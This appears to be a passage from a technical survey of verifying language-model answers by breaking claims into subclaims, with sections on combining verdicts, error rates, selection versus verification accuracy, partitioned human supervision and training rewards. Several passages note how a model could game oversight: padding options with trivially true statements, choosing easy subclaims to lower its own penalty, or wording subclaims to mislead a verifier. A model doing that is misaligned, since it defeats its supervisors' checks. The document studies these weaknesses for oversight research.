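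The verifier's confidence rose in all six cases relative to most of the fixed methods, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here. The figures 83.5% and 39.2% recur across several fixed methods, which would happen if those methods gave every claim the same verdict. That verdict was probably "false", since a claim with four facts fails if any of them does. If so, learned splitting mainly made the verifier accept more claims and did little to find the right size for the subclaims. Accepting more claims raises accuracy when most claims are true and lowers it when most are false.

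Asking for one overall verdict sometimes works better than asking for separate verdicts on each subclaim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro improved their verifier's accuracy by giving it a list of small questions to guide one overall judgement. When they added a step that answered each question explicitly before the final judgement, accuracy often fell. They suggest that errors in the intermediate answers carried over into the final judgement. A supervisor who relies on verdicts for each subclaim faces the same risk.

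### Three rules for combining verdicts

Lu and colleagues use a logical AND, which requires every subclaim to pass. Entailer multiplies the subclaims' probabilities, and Balepur and colleagues calculate the fraction of subclaims that hold. These rules can give different results for the same verdicts. Suppose a verifier assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 to B1, B2 and B3, assigns 0.95 and 0.10 to A1 and A2, and counts anything above 0.5 as a pass.

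| Case | Logical AND | Product | Fraction satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, with three subclaims | Accept | 0.60 | 3 of 3 |
| A, with two subclaims | Reject | 0.10 | 1 of 2 |
| A, with three idle truths added (0.99 each) | Reject | 0.09 | 4 of 5 |

The last row shows the main weakness of the fraction. Someone who wants A to look good can add statements such as "Mara worked at the harbour", and each one raises the score even though the false subclaim remains. Balepur and colleagues had a harmless version of this problem. The first claim on their lists gave only the type of the answer (for example, that it is a person) and was almost always true, so they left it out of the count.

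Padding does not help under the other two rules. But the AND rule is brittle. If the verifier's probability for B3 fell from 0.70 to 0.49, the rule would reject B, while the product would fall only to 0.42 and B would still be far ahead of A. The product's drawback is that it shrinks as the list grows. Two subclaims at 0.9 give 0.81 and five give 0.59, so a carefully argued option can lose to one with a short, vague case.

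*Bonsai* (Sanders and Van Durme, 2026) converts each option in a multiple-choice question into a statement and splits it into a tree of subclaims, usually two at a time, until the pieces are too small to split or the tree reaches a depth limit. It then retrieves several pieces of evidence for each leaf, meaning each subclaim that isn't split further. A language model gives the leaf a starting probability and adjusts that probability as it reads each piece of evidence. For a statement about the Webb telescope's first images, for example, the probability went from 30% to 70% and then to 80% as the model read descriptions of a video.

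Bonsai can combine the leaves without assuming they are independent. If a statement consists of parts A and B, its probability is P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B), so the model scores one part assuming the other is true. This matters when the parts overlap. If Mara learned of the hidden report (B2), then the foreman must have hidden one (B1), so the probability of B1 given B2 is 1, and B1 should not lower the product a second time.

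The formula assumes that the parts add up to exactly the original statement, and Bonsai does not separately check the inference. Sanders and Van Durme found that multiplying the leaves' probabilities penalised options with more leaves, as in the calculation above. Averaging avoids this, but it lets an option survive even if one leaf is very improbable. They therefore multiplied on a science test, where the options had similar numbers of leaves, and averaged on TVQA, a test about television episodes, where the numbers were less similar. They also removed leaves that followed from the rival options too, since these cannot help to choose between them.

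With these fixed rules, Bonsai scored 87.7% on the science questions and 65.5% on TVQA. When GPT-4o read the leaves and their probabilities and chose the answer itself, the scores rose to 95.6% and 68.8%. Sanders and Van Durme think GPT-4o implicitly accounts for the size of the tree and the links between leaves. But GPT-4o alone scored 96.0% on a closely related set of science questions, so it may have already known the answers. When GPT-4o makes the choice, a person can no longer recompute the answer from the verdicts, which was much of the reason for splitting the claim.

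### How errors add up

Every verifier makes mistakes, and breaking a claim into subclaims gives her more chances to make them. Her *true-pass rate* is how often she accepts a true claim, and her *false-pass rate* is how often she accepts a false one. Suppose an answer depends on five small subclaims, and she judges each with a true-pass rate of 0.95 and a false-pass rate of 0.2.

Under the AND rule, a true answer is accepted only if she passes all five subclaims. If her errors are independent, this happens with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. An answer with one false subclaim is accepted only if she passes the four true subclaims and wrongly passes the false one, which happens with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.2 = 0.16. Checking the whole claim at once is harder, so we assume that she would then accept a true answer with probability 0.85 and a false one with probability 0.30. The table also includes a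 looser rule that accepts an answer if at least four of the five subclaims pass.

| | Five subclaims, all must pass | Five subclaims, four must pass | One check of the whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer accepted | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Answer with one false subclaim accepted | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Splitting the claim roughly halves the share of wrong answers that get through, but it also rejects more right ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, splitting is better unless more than about 64% of the answers are right to begin with. The looser rule is useless here because it allows the one failure that the supervisor needs to act on.

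Longer lists make the trade-off worse. With ten subclaims, a true answer passes only 60% of the time. With five, the verifier would need a true-pass rate of about 0.97 on each subclaim to match the single check's 0.85. The extra true subclaims also don't help her catch the false one. Her false-pass rate on that subclaim is 0.2, and the rate for the whole answer falls to 0.16 only because she sometimes rejects a true subclaim by mistake, and so rejects the false answer for the wrong reason.

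All of this assumes that the verifier's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one subclaim does not make a mistake on another more likely. That is doubtful when one model judges every subclaim, or when one person has misread the story. If the errors are correlated but their rates stay the same, a true answer's chance of surviving can be higher than 0.77. It rises to 0.95 if the mistakes on true subclaims always occur together.

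Correlated errors do damage when an answer has several false subclaims. If the verifier's errors are independent, she will accept an answer with two false subclaims only 3% of the time (0.95³ × 0.2²). If whatever misleads her about one also misleads her about the other, she could accept it as much as 20% of the time. Several errors in an argument should make it easier to catch, but correlation can remove that benefit entirely. The error rates may also change if someone words the subclaims to mislead her, which a later section covers.

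Combining the verdicts on subclaims cannot reveal a gap in the decomposition. If all five subclaims are true but do not establish the answer, a wrong answer passes with probability 0.77, as often as a right one. Entailer addresses this by also judging the inference from the subclaims to the answer. If the verifier judges inferences as reliably as subclaims, this sixth check lowers the chance of passing from 0.77 to 0.15 for the wrong answer and from 0.77 to 0.74 for a right one. This seems well worth it, though the assumption may be optimistic, since judging whether five statements establish a conclusion is harder than looking up any one of them.

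### One large check or several small ones

The comparison above gives the verifier five checks on one side and one on the other, but doesn't account for how much work each takes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, hold the total effort fixed. A person can put it all into one check of the whole claim or divide it among n smaller checks. They then ask when the smaller checks meet two targets that the single check misses: a probability of at most δ of accepting a false claim, and of at most γ of rejecting a true one.

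Three quantities describe a check.

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest model gives her an adequate response to work with.

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake, so the probability that it passes one check is at most 1 − c(1 − q). If all n checks are alike and all must pass, they meet both targets when

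[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ ≤ δ and (a × c)ⁿ ≥ 1 − γ.

Splitting has two disadvantages in this model. A true claim must pass n checks instead of one, and each check gets only a share of the effort, which tends to lower c. But a smaller check also gives the person less to read and keep in mind, a burden Zhang and colleagues call cognitive load, and this raises c. Splitting helps only if the load of each check falls far enough to outweigh both disadvantages.

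The worked example is a check of a matrix multiplication, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.10. The person can either redo the whole multiplication or run five quick randomised tests, each of which detects a wrong product at least half the time.

| Method, with equal total effort | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least | Both targets met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
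| Five randomised tests | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The five tests meet both targets by only a thin margin. The checker must carry out each one correctly at least 98.9% of the time, whereas 95% would be enough for the full multiplication. Zhang and colleagues assumed the loads rather than measuring them on people. If they halve the assumed load of the full multiplication, it also meets both targets and accepts more true claims than the five tests do. More expertise can have the same effect, because an expert can handle the full multiplication.

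Their bounds require q and c to hold at every step whatever has happened before, even when the model adapts its replies to earlier checks. This is a demanding condition, although it doesn't require errors to be independent. Mathematics guarantees q for a matrix product, but nothing guarantees it for a claim about why Mara quit.

The example also differs from an ordinary decomposition in that every test bears on the whole product, whereas a false answer may have only one false subclaim. Suppose a person draws one of five subclaims at random each time, judges it correctly 95% of the time and, in the worst case, passes it whenever she errs. An answer with one false subclaim passes a draw with probability 0.81, and she needs 15 draws to bring its chance of passing them all below 5%. A true answer would pass all 15 draws only 46% of the time. If she checked each of the five subclaims once instead,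 a false answer would pass at most 5% of the time and a true answer 77% of the time. Random draws make sense when the list is too long to finish, but even then they may take more checks than the budget allows. Zhang and colleagues describe a review of a conference schedule where this happens.

In simulations on difficult question sets, including GPQA Diamond, one language model gave an answer with a set of checkable subclaims, and another accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. Answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

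## How accuracy on claims relates to accuracy on questions

Splitting a question into K claims creates two ways to score a verifier. *Verification accuracy* is the share of individual claims she judges correctly, and *selection accuracy* is the share of questions on which she chooses the right option. Neither number determines the other. Two verifiers can both score 75% on claims, yet one may have no answer to any question while the other chooses the right option every time.

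### The score for rejecting everything

A four-option question gives one true root claim and three false ones, so a verifier who marks every claim false without reading anything is right on 75% of the claims. With ten options, the figure is 90%. On the question about Mara, this verifier correctly rejects A, C and D but wrongly rejects B, so she has no option left to choose.

*Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging her accuracy on true claims and her accuracy on false ones. If s is her true-pass rate and f is her false-pass rate,

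balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − f) / 2.

Rejecting every claim, accepting every claim and tossing a coin now all score 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this kind of measure for models that judge other models' outputs, because it does not depend on how many of the claims are true. Its argument uses a closely related statistic, Youden's J, which is s − f. A verifier who guesses has a J of 0.

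Some verifiers do reject everything in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check whether an AI agent has completed its task. In one batch of 222 programs, 68 to 75 rejected every test case, depending on the condition. These programs produced over 93% of all false rejections.

### From four verdicts to one answer

The right option is the only one accepted if the verifier passes it and rejects all K − 1 wrong options. If her errors are independent, the probability of this is

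s(1 − f)^(K−1).

A verifier with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 judges 90% of claims correctly. On four-option questions, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66, so she accepts the right option and no others on only 66% of questions. The table shows what happens if, on the rest, she picks at random among the options she accepted, or among all four if she accepted none.

| Options accepted | Share of questions | Chance of then picking the right one |
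|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 65.6% | 1 |
| The right one and one wrong one | 21.9% | 1/2 |
| The right one and two or three wrong ones | 2.5% | 1/3 or 1/4 |
| None | 7.3% | 1/4 |
| Only wrong ones | 2.7% | 0 |

Multiplying the values in each row and adding the products gives a selection accuracy of 79%. The same 90% verification accuracy can give a different selection accuracy, depending on which kind of error she makes.

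| True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Verification accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Right option alone accepted | Selection accuracy with random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 1.00 | 0.13 | 90% | 93% | 65% | 82% |

Balanced accuracy is the better guide to selection here, but the result also depends on the number of options. With ten options, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 still give 90% verification accuracy, but the verifier accepts only the right option on 35% of questions. To do so on 90% of questions, she would have to cut both error rates to about 1%.

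Independence is a strong assumption here, as it was for subclaims. With the same two rates and four options, the 66% could be as high as 90% if all her errors fell on the same tenth of the questions, or as low as 60% if no question had more than one error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an analysis of how to spend computing time on imperfect verifiers, lets both rates vary from task to task. If she is perfect on half the questions and has s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 on the other half, her average rates are still 0.9 and 0.1, but she accepts only the right option on 70% of all questions.

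### Checking only the model's own answer

A supervisor who checks a single proposed answer needs a different conversion. If the model is right on a share A of the questions, the share of accepted answers that are right is

As / (As + (1 − A)f).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, if a model is right 60% of the time, the answers the verifier accepts are right 93% of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that a model approaches this accuracy if it keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, and calls the improvement over the model's own accuracy the verifier gain. The gain is 33 points here, but only about 4 points for a model that is already right 95% of the time.

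This calculation needs the false-pass rate, f, for the wrong answers the model proposes, which are probably more convincing than the average wrong option. A verifier may easily reject the claim that Mara quit because of illness, which the passage never mentions, but accept the claim that she quit for better pay. Measuring f over all the wrong options would then overstate how many of the model's mistakes the verifier catches.

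The problem can be severe when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that the odds of a verification error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a verifier that wrongly rejected 2% of right answers would accept about 53% of wrong ones.

Taking a majority vote over repeated checks by the same verifier can make results worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds that, when a model can keep trying, voting hurts if it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, if each check accepts a right answer with probability 0.9 and a convincing wrong answer with probability 0.7, a vote over three checks raises these to 0.97 and 0.78. The relative increase is larger for the wrong answer.

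### Rejecting every option and still choosing correctly

A verifier who gives probabilities instead of plain verdicts can also do much better at selection than at verification. Suppose she assigns these to the four claims about Mara:

| Option | Probability that it is correct | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, better pay | 0.30 | False |
| B, the hidden report | 0.40 | False |
| C, illness | 0.05 | False |
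| D, the harbour's closure | 0.10 | False |

She rejects all four, so her verification accuracy is 75% and her balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as if she had read nothing. But if she picks the option with the highest probability, she picks B. If the right option always has the highest probability, her selection accuracy is 100%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would correct her verdicts on this question, but it may not help on others. On a harder question she might give the right option 0.20 and the others less, and any threshold that accepts that option would also accept A here. Selecting an answer only requires her to rank the options correctly within each question, while verifying one also requires her probabilities to be comparable between questions. A supervisor deciding whether to accept a single answer needs that comparability, but a high test score is evidence only of correct ranking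 within questions.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o accepted 95% of correct options and 27% of wrong ones on MMLU questions that it always answered correctly. This gives a verification accuracy of about 79%, compared with a selection accuracy that is 100% by construction. If the errors were independent, GPT-4o would accept the correct option and reject all the others on only 37% of these questions.

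### Three ways to ask the same question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared selection and verification with a third format, in which the model sees no options and writes its own answer. In each format, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. For verification, it judged each option separately and got credit only if every verdict was right. The formula s(1 − f)^(K−1) estimates the probability of getting every verdict right.

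The researchers then used Scott's π to measure how well each way of scoring agreed, problem by problem, with the program's check of the written answers. Scott's π is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than expected by chance.

| Way of scoring | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Model chooses from all the options | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
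| DeepSeek-V3 judges the written answer without the answer key | 0.72 |
| A 1.7-billion-parameter model compares the written answer with the key | 0.97 |

The model scored about 50% under verification and about 52% when its written answers were compared with the key. An agreement of 0.43 at those scores means the two formats gave different results on roughly 28% of the problems. The averages are close because the differences run in both directions. With ordinary multiple choice, by contrast, 85% of the disagreements were problems where the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer itself.

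Shortcuts in the options probably explain some of this. When Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick answers without seeing the questions, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU where guessing among ten options would score 10%.

They also argue that verification is strictly harder than selection. A perfect verifier can answer any multiple-choice question by checking each option and returning the one she accepts. But a perfect selector relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right, so her skill at choosing doesn't enable her to reject a wrong answer shown on its own.

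The argument is sound for perfect verifiers and selectors, but it does not establish how imperfect ones compare. Chandak and colleagues also tested Qwen models of several sizes, which scored much higher at choosing than at verifying on both MATH and MMLU-Pro. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because full credit for verifying requires a correct verdict on every option. A model that judged each claim correctly 90% of the time would get full credit on only about a third of ten-option questions. The models seldom got every verdict right, but they may still judge single claims fairly well.

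### When separate verdicts beat one choice

The image tests described earlier gave the opposite result, with true-or-false verdicts leading to better choices than ordinary selection. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Zero-Shot Referring Expression Comprehension via Vision-Language True/False Verification*, offer a formula that explains when this should happen. They consider two options, one right and one wrong. If the model accepts exactly one, it returns that option. If it accepts both or neither, it chooses between them in the ordinary way and is right with probability p. The accuracy of the whole procedure is then

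s(1 − f) + [sf + (1 − s)(1 − f)]p.

The first term covers the cases where the verdicts alone give the right answer, and the second covers the ties. This beats a single ordinary choice whenever

p < s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + f(1 − s)].

With s = 0.7 and f = 0.3, the threshold is 0.845, so even a mediocre verifier beats a single selection unless the selection is right at least about 85% of the time.

Verification uses two verdicts and sometimes a third request to break a tie, while selection uses one request. In this model, the extra requests can account for verification's entire advantage. If every step is right with probability 0.7, verification scores 78.4%, and so does a majority vote over three independent selections with the same accuracy. The two scores are equal at any accuracy, because with two options each verdict is in effect a vote for one of them.

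Liu and Hu reply that repeated selections are not independent, because a model shown the same question again tends to repeat its mistake. Their data support this. On RefCOCO, GPT-5 scored 70.1% with one selection and 71.7% with a vote over three. If the selections had been independent, the vote would have scored at least 78%. True-or-false verdicts scored 79.3%, and on two related tests they beat the vote by 6.8 and 2.5 points.

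The reply does not fully answer the objection, because a vote over three selections still uses fewer requests than one verdict per box when an image has many boxes. Renumbering the boxes for each selection might also have produced more varied mistakes, but the paper does not report testing this. The experiment does support the claim that asking about different options gives more new information than asking the same question again.

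### Models checking their own choices

If selection and verification were nearly the same ability, a model that chose well should also be good at identifying which of its choices were right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small open models on ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which includes wrong options that reflect common misconceptions. Each model picked the option to whose words it assigned the highest average probability. The model was then shown its choice and asked whether it was correct, and the probability it assigned to "True" was used as its confidence.

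The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | ARC: selection accuracy | ARC: AUROC of self-check | TruthfulQA: selection accuracy | TruthfulQA: AUROC of self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.886 | 52.9% | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.759 | 46.8% | 0.608 |
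| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.765 | 43.9% | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 0.463 | 40.1% | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.525 | 26.5% | 0.363 |

Qwen 7B's selection accuracy fell by 7 points between the two tests, but its self-check went from very informative to only moderately informative. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. One plausible explanation is that a model with a misconception will both choose the wrong answer and approve it, though Phalod notes that the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

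For deciding when to trust an answer, the best self-check was useful. If Qwen 7B kept only the half of its ARC answers in which it was most confident, 12% of them were wrong, compared with 40% of all its answers. But the extra request was not always worth making. On TruthfulQA, the total probability of an option's words, which is available without a second request, gave Qwen 7B an AUROC of 0.742, against 0.667 for the self-check. (The two figures concern slightly different sets of answers, because the two scores sometimes favour different options.)

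Phalod also found cases where self-checking ranked the answers better but gave a worse Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. A verifier's scores can therefore show which answers are more likely to be correct even when they are poor estimates of how likely. The models tested were small and had to give their verdict in a single word, so stronger models that reason first may well do better.

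### Judging two answers side by side

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, compared grading solutions one at a time with grading them in pairs. A model wrote 16 solutions to a programming or mathematics problem and then graded them from 1 to 10. When it graded them one at a time, the solution with the highest grade won. When it graded them in pairs, the researchers ran a tournament that gave every solution a few comparisons and then used the rest on solutions with similar records.

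A clear win counts for more than a narrow one in this tournament because each comparison's weight is proportional to the difference in grades. If a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6, the weights are 6/9 and 1/9. Its score is 6/7, or 0.86, whereas counting wins equally would give 0.5.

On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the open model GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct solution 66.1% of the time when it graded solutions separately and 73.3% when it compared them in pairs. On 300 real software bugs, the same change raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 28.3% to 33.3%. Taking the model's first attempt gave 26.3%.

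The main problem with grading solutions separately was that too many received the same grade. On one problem, only 4 of 16 solutions were correct, but the model gave 12 of the 16 full marks and selected one that was too slow. On another, it gave the only correct solution an 8 and a wrong one a 10. Comparing solutions directly found a correct one on both problems.

The tournament used up to three times as many judging requests as the separate grades. With the total fixed at 64 requests, including those for writing the solutions, pairs still led separate grades by about 45% to 33% for a 4-billion-parameter model on the programming tests. Each paired request contains two solutions to read, so equal numbers of requests do not mean equal computation, but the lead is large enough that it would probably survive a stricter comparison. In the later version of *V1* presented at the machine-learning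 conference ICML, most of the gain remained when a smaller model judged a larger one's answers.

This result and the image results both fit the view that comparing a few strong candidates works better than grading each one alone or choosing from a long list. They seem to conflict because, in the image results, separate verdicts did better than comparing all the options. But when the model accepted several options, Hu and Liu put only those through another round, whereas Singh and colleagues gave the separate grades no second round.

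For oversight, pairwise comparison has the same weakness as any form of selection. A supervisor who compared "better pay" with "illness" would probably prefer "better pay", but the comparison wouldn't help her learn that both are wrong.

### Estimating accuracy when specialists can only rule options out

Question accuracy can be worked out from verdicts on single options if the option to check is chosen at random. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this for problems that no single expert can solve. For example, a cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but may be able to rule out heart disease, which amounts to a verdict of "false" on one option.

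Their procedure assigns one specialist to each of the K options. For each question, a program picks a specialist at random and asks whether her option is correct. If she says yes, her option becomes an ordinary answer key for the question, and if she says no, it is recorded as ruled out. Because the specialist is picked at random, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

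Now let the model answer the questions that have a ruled-out option, and let A be its accuracy. When it is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and that option is the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). So the rate R at which the model picks the ruled-out option is

R = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

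and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)R.

Suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions and picks the ruled-out option on 24 of them. R is 8%, so its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%. Counting every answer that avoids the ruled-out option as correct would give 92%.

The estimate depends heavily on specialists choosing at random which wrong option to rule out. If they always ruled out the most tempting one, and the model picked that option whenever it answered incorrectly, R would be 24% and the formula would give 28% instead of 76%. If they always ruled out an absurd option that the model never picks, the formula would give 100%. The estimate would also fall from 76% to about 72% if specialists wrongly ruled out the right answer on 2% of the questions.

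Ruled-out options also provide less information than an answer key. A developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many of them to get an equally precise estimate. This is 3.6 times as many for the model in the example, or about 1,090 instead of 300, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

Yin and colleagues tried the estimate on existing tests, using GPT-5-nano for the first three in the table and GPT-4.1-nano for MATH. Each figure after ± is the average standard deviation of an estimate.

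| Test | Full answer key | 300 ordinary labels | 300 ruled-out options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 |
| MedQA (4 options) | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 |
| GPQA (4 options, 120 labels) | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 |
| MATH (5 options) | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 |

The estimates are close to the figures from the full answer key, but their errors are two to three times as large as those from ordinary labels. Combining both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise estimate, reduced the average gap from the full-key figures to 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. A program, rather than specialists, generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys, so the experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how reliably real specialists would rule options out.

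The researchers also used these labels to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the agents it found beat several hand-designed ones. They tried both the raw rate of avoiding the ruled-out option and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever did better. For one search method on GPQA, the raw rate led to an agent that scored 47.2%, compared with 42.4% for the corrected accuracy. On medical abstracts, the corrected accuracy did better, with 67.8% compared with 61.6%. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the correction multiplying the noise by K − 1, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The correction multiplies real differences between agents by the same factor and never changes which of two agents ranks higher on the same labels.

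## Using the truth values of subclaims as a training signal

The simplest way to train a model on multiple-choice questions is to reward the right letter, but this also rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 60%. It guesses right on a quarter of those, so it scores 40% + 15% = 55%, and about 27% of its rewarded answers (15/55) are guesses.

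With GRPO, the effect on training can be larger than one would expect from the 27% figure. In a simplified case where GRPO samples eight answers per question and the model either knows the answer or guesses, the whole training signal comes from guesses. When the model knows the answer, all eight samples earn the same reward, so the question adds nothing to training. When it guesses, about 90% of the groups of eight contain both right and wrong letters, and training reinforces whatever the model happened to write before the right ones.

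Real models usually have partial understanding and pick the right letter more often when they reason well, so rewarding the letter still favours better reasoning on average. The effect of pure luck tends to cancel out over many questions, but the effect of shortcuts does not. For example, if the right option is usually the longest, rewarding the letter trains the model to pick long options.

Requiring a model to judge subclaims as well as answer the question makes it less likely to be rewarded for a lucky guess. Suppose it must judge three given subclaims, each as likely to be true as false, and is rewarded only if everything is right. A model that guesses every part succeeds about 3% of the time (1/4 × 1/8). If the model always judges the subclaims correctly when it isn't guessing the answer, guesses fall from 27% to under 5% of its rewarded outputs. This only works if someone else chooses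 the subclaims, since a model that writes its own can choose ones that are obviously true.

### Where the labels come from

An answer key labels the options but not their subclaims, so a developer needs another source for the subclaim labels. The table compares four sources on subclaim A2 ("Mara accepted the offer") from the Mara example, which is false.

| Source of the label | How it would label A2 | Main weakness |
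|---|---|---|
| A rule or an engine | It could not, though it could check a sum or a chess move | Covers few kinds of claim |
| A stronger model as oracle | Reads the passage and answers "false" | Its mistakes become training targets |
| People | Read the passage and answer "false" | Slow and expensive, and people may misjudge hard claims |
| The parent's label | Copies "false" from option A | Mislabels the true parts of false claims |

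Using a stronger model to label leaf claims is convenient in experiments, but no stronger model is available when supervising the strongest model, which is the case that matters most. The method then works only if the leaf claims are simple enough for a weaker model or a person to label.

Copying the parent claim's label to its subclaims requires no extra labeling, and it works for true claims when the subclaims all follow from the parent. If a claim is false, at least one subclaim in a complete decomposition must be false, but the parent's label does not show which one. Copying "false" from option A gives the right label for A2 but the wrong one for A1, since another employer did offer Mara better pay. A verifier trained on the wrong label learns to reject a statement that the passage supports.

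These errors can be common. Suppose a four-option question has two subclaims per option, and each wrong option has one false subclaim. Five of the eight subclaims are true, but copying marks three of those five as false.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes a system that copied labels in this way, built for a contest in fact-checking claims that involve numbers. For each claim, the system ranks several lines of reasoning written by a language model and decides whether the claim is true, false or conflicting.

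In one version, a small Llama model split each claim into at most two subclaims, and each subclaim was added to the training data with the original claim's verdict as its label. At test time, the system averaged its scores for the claim and its subclaims. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses claims that belong to a class or wrongly assigns claims to it.

| English test set | Without subclaims | With subclaims |
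|---|---|---|
| True claims | 72.42 | 64.68 |
| False claims | 88.77 | 89.34 |
| Conflicting claims | 12.74 | 13.33 |
| Macro-F1 (average over the classes), as reported | 58.98 | 55.79 |

The three scores without subclaims average 57.98, not the reported 58.98, so one figure in that column is probably wrong. On these figures, the whole loss is on true claims, as one would expect if mislabelled subclaims had made the verifier reject claims too readily. But the experiment does not isolate that cause, because the version with subclaims also changed how the system scored claims at test time. Sinha and Shrestha attribute the loss to noise from the splitting.

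A developer can use the parent's label without copying it to each subclaim. The verifier judges each subclaim, a rule combines the verdicts, and the reward depends on whether the result matches the parent's label. For option A, the verdicts "true" for A1 and "false" for A2 combine to "false", which matches the label. But a verifier that rejected A1 and accepted A2 would earn the same reward, so this signal is weaker than a correct label on each subclaim.

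### Rewarding the verifier for honest probabilities

Truth values can train three different models, and each needs a different reward.

| Model in training | What it produces | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A probability that a subclaim is true | A probability close to the label |
| Decomposer | Subclaims, or questions about them | Subclaims that lead a judge to the right verdict on the whole claim |
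| Answering model | An answer and the claims that support it | A right answer and true claims |

Guan and Hou trained a prover and an estimator together on QuALITY (described in a later section). Of the other training studies covered here, only *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice options. The rest were mainly on fact-checking, chess, arithmetic, instruction following, biographies and code, so their results may not apply to multiple choice.

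A verifier that states probabilities needs a reward that it maximises by being honest. The Brier score, used as a penalty, has this property. Suppose that, as far as the verifier can tell, a subclaim is true with probability p, and the verifier states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the subclaim is true and q² if it is false. The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

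Both sides multiply out to q² − 2pq + p. The verifier cannot change p(1 − p), so its average loss is lowest when (q − p)² is zero, which happens only when q equals p.

For example, suppose the verifier estimates a probability of 0.7 that B3 ("Nothing else in the passage accounts for her quitting") is true. Its average penalty is 0.21 if it states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.5 and 0.30 if it states 1. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the best choice would be to state 1, because when p is above 0.5, the expected difference falls steadily as q rises.

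A verifier that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25, because its error is always one half. But a score below 0.25 does not prove that the verifier has learned anything about individual claims. On the root claims of four-option questions, a quarter of which are true, a verifier that always outputs 0.25 scores 0.19.

The verifier also learns to predict the labels, which may differ from the truth. In the copying example, three of the five true subclaims are labelled "false". A verifier that recognised a subclaim as true, but could not tell which option it came from, would score best by stating a probability of 0.4.

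The derivation also assumes that the verifier does not influence which claims it judges. If the same model both chooses and judges the subclaims, it can lower its penalty by choosing statements like "Mara worked at the harbour", which it can judge with near certainty.

### Rewarding the decomposer for useful subclaims

Rewarding a decomposer for true subclaims would train it to write safe, irrelevant ones. The reward has to measure whether the subclaims help someone reach the right verdict.

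Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to read a claim and a document, ask questions about parts of the claim, and answer them from the document. The model then gives a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". They trained it with GRPO, using the sum of seven rewards. Four of these cover the format, the verdict, the number of questions and how little the questions overlap. For the other three, a 32-billion-parameter model judges the decomposition.

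The coverage reward tests whether the answers are enough to decide the claim. The judge predicts a verdict from the claim and the answers, without the document. The model gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. If the decomposition leaves out something important, the judge will probably get the verdict wrong.

The necessity reward repeats this test with one answer left out at a time.

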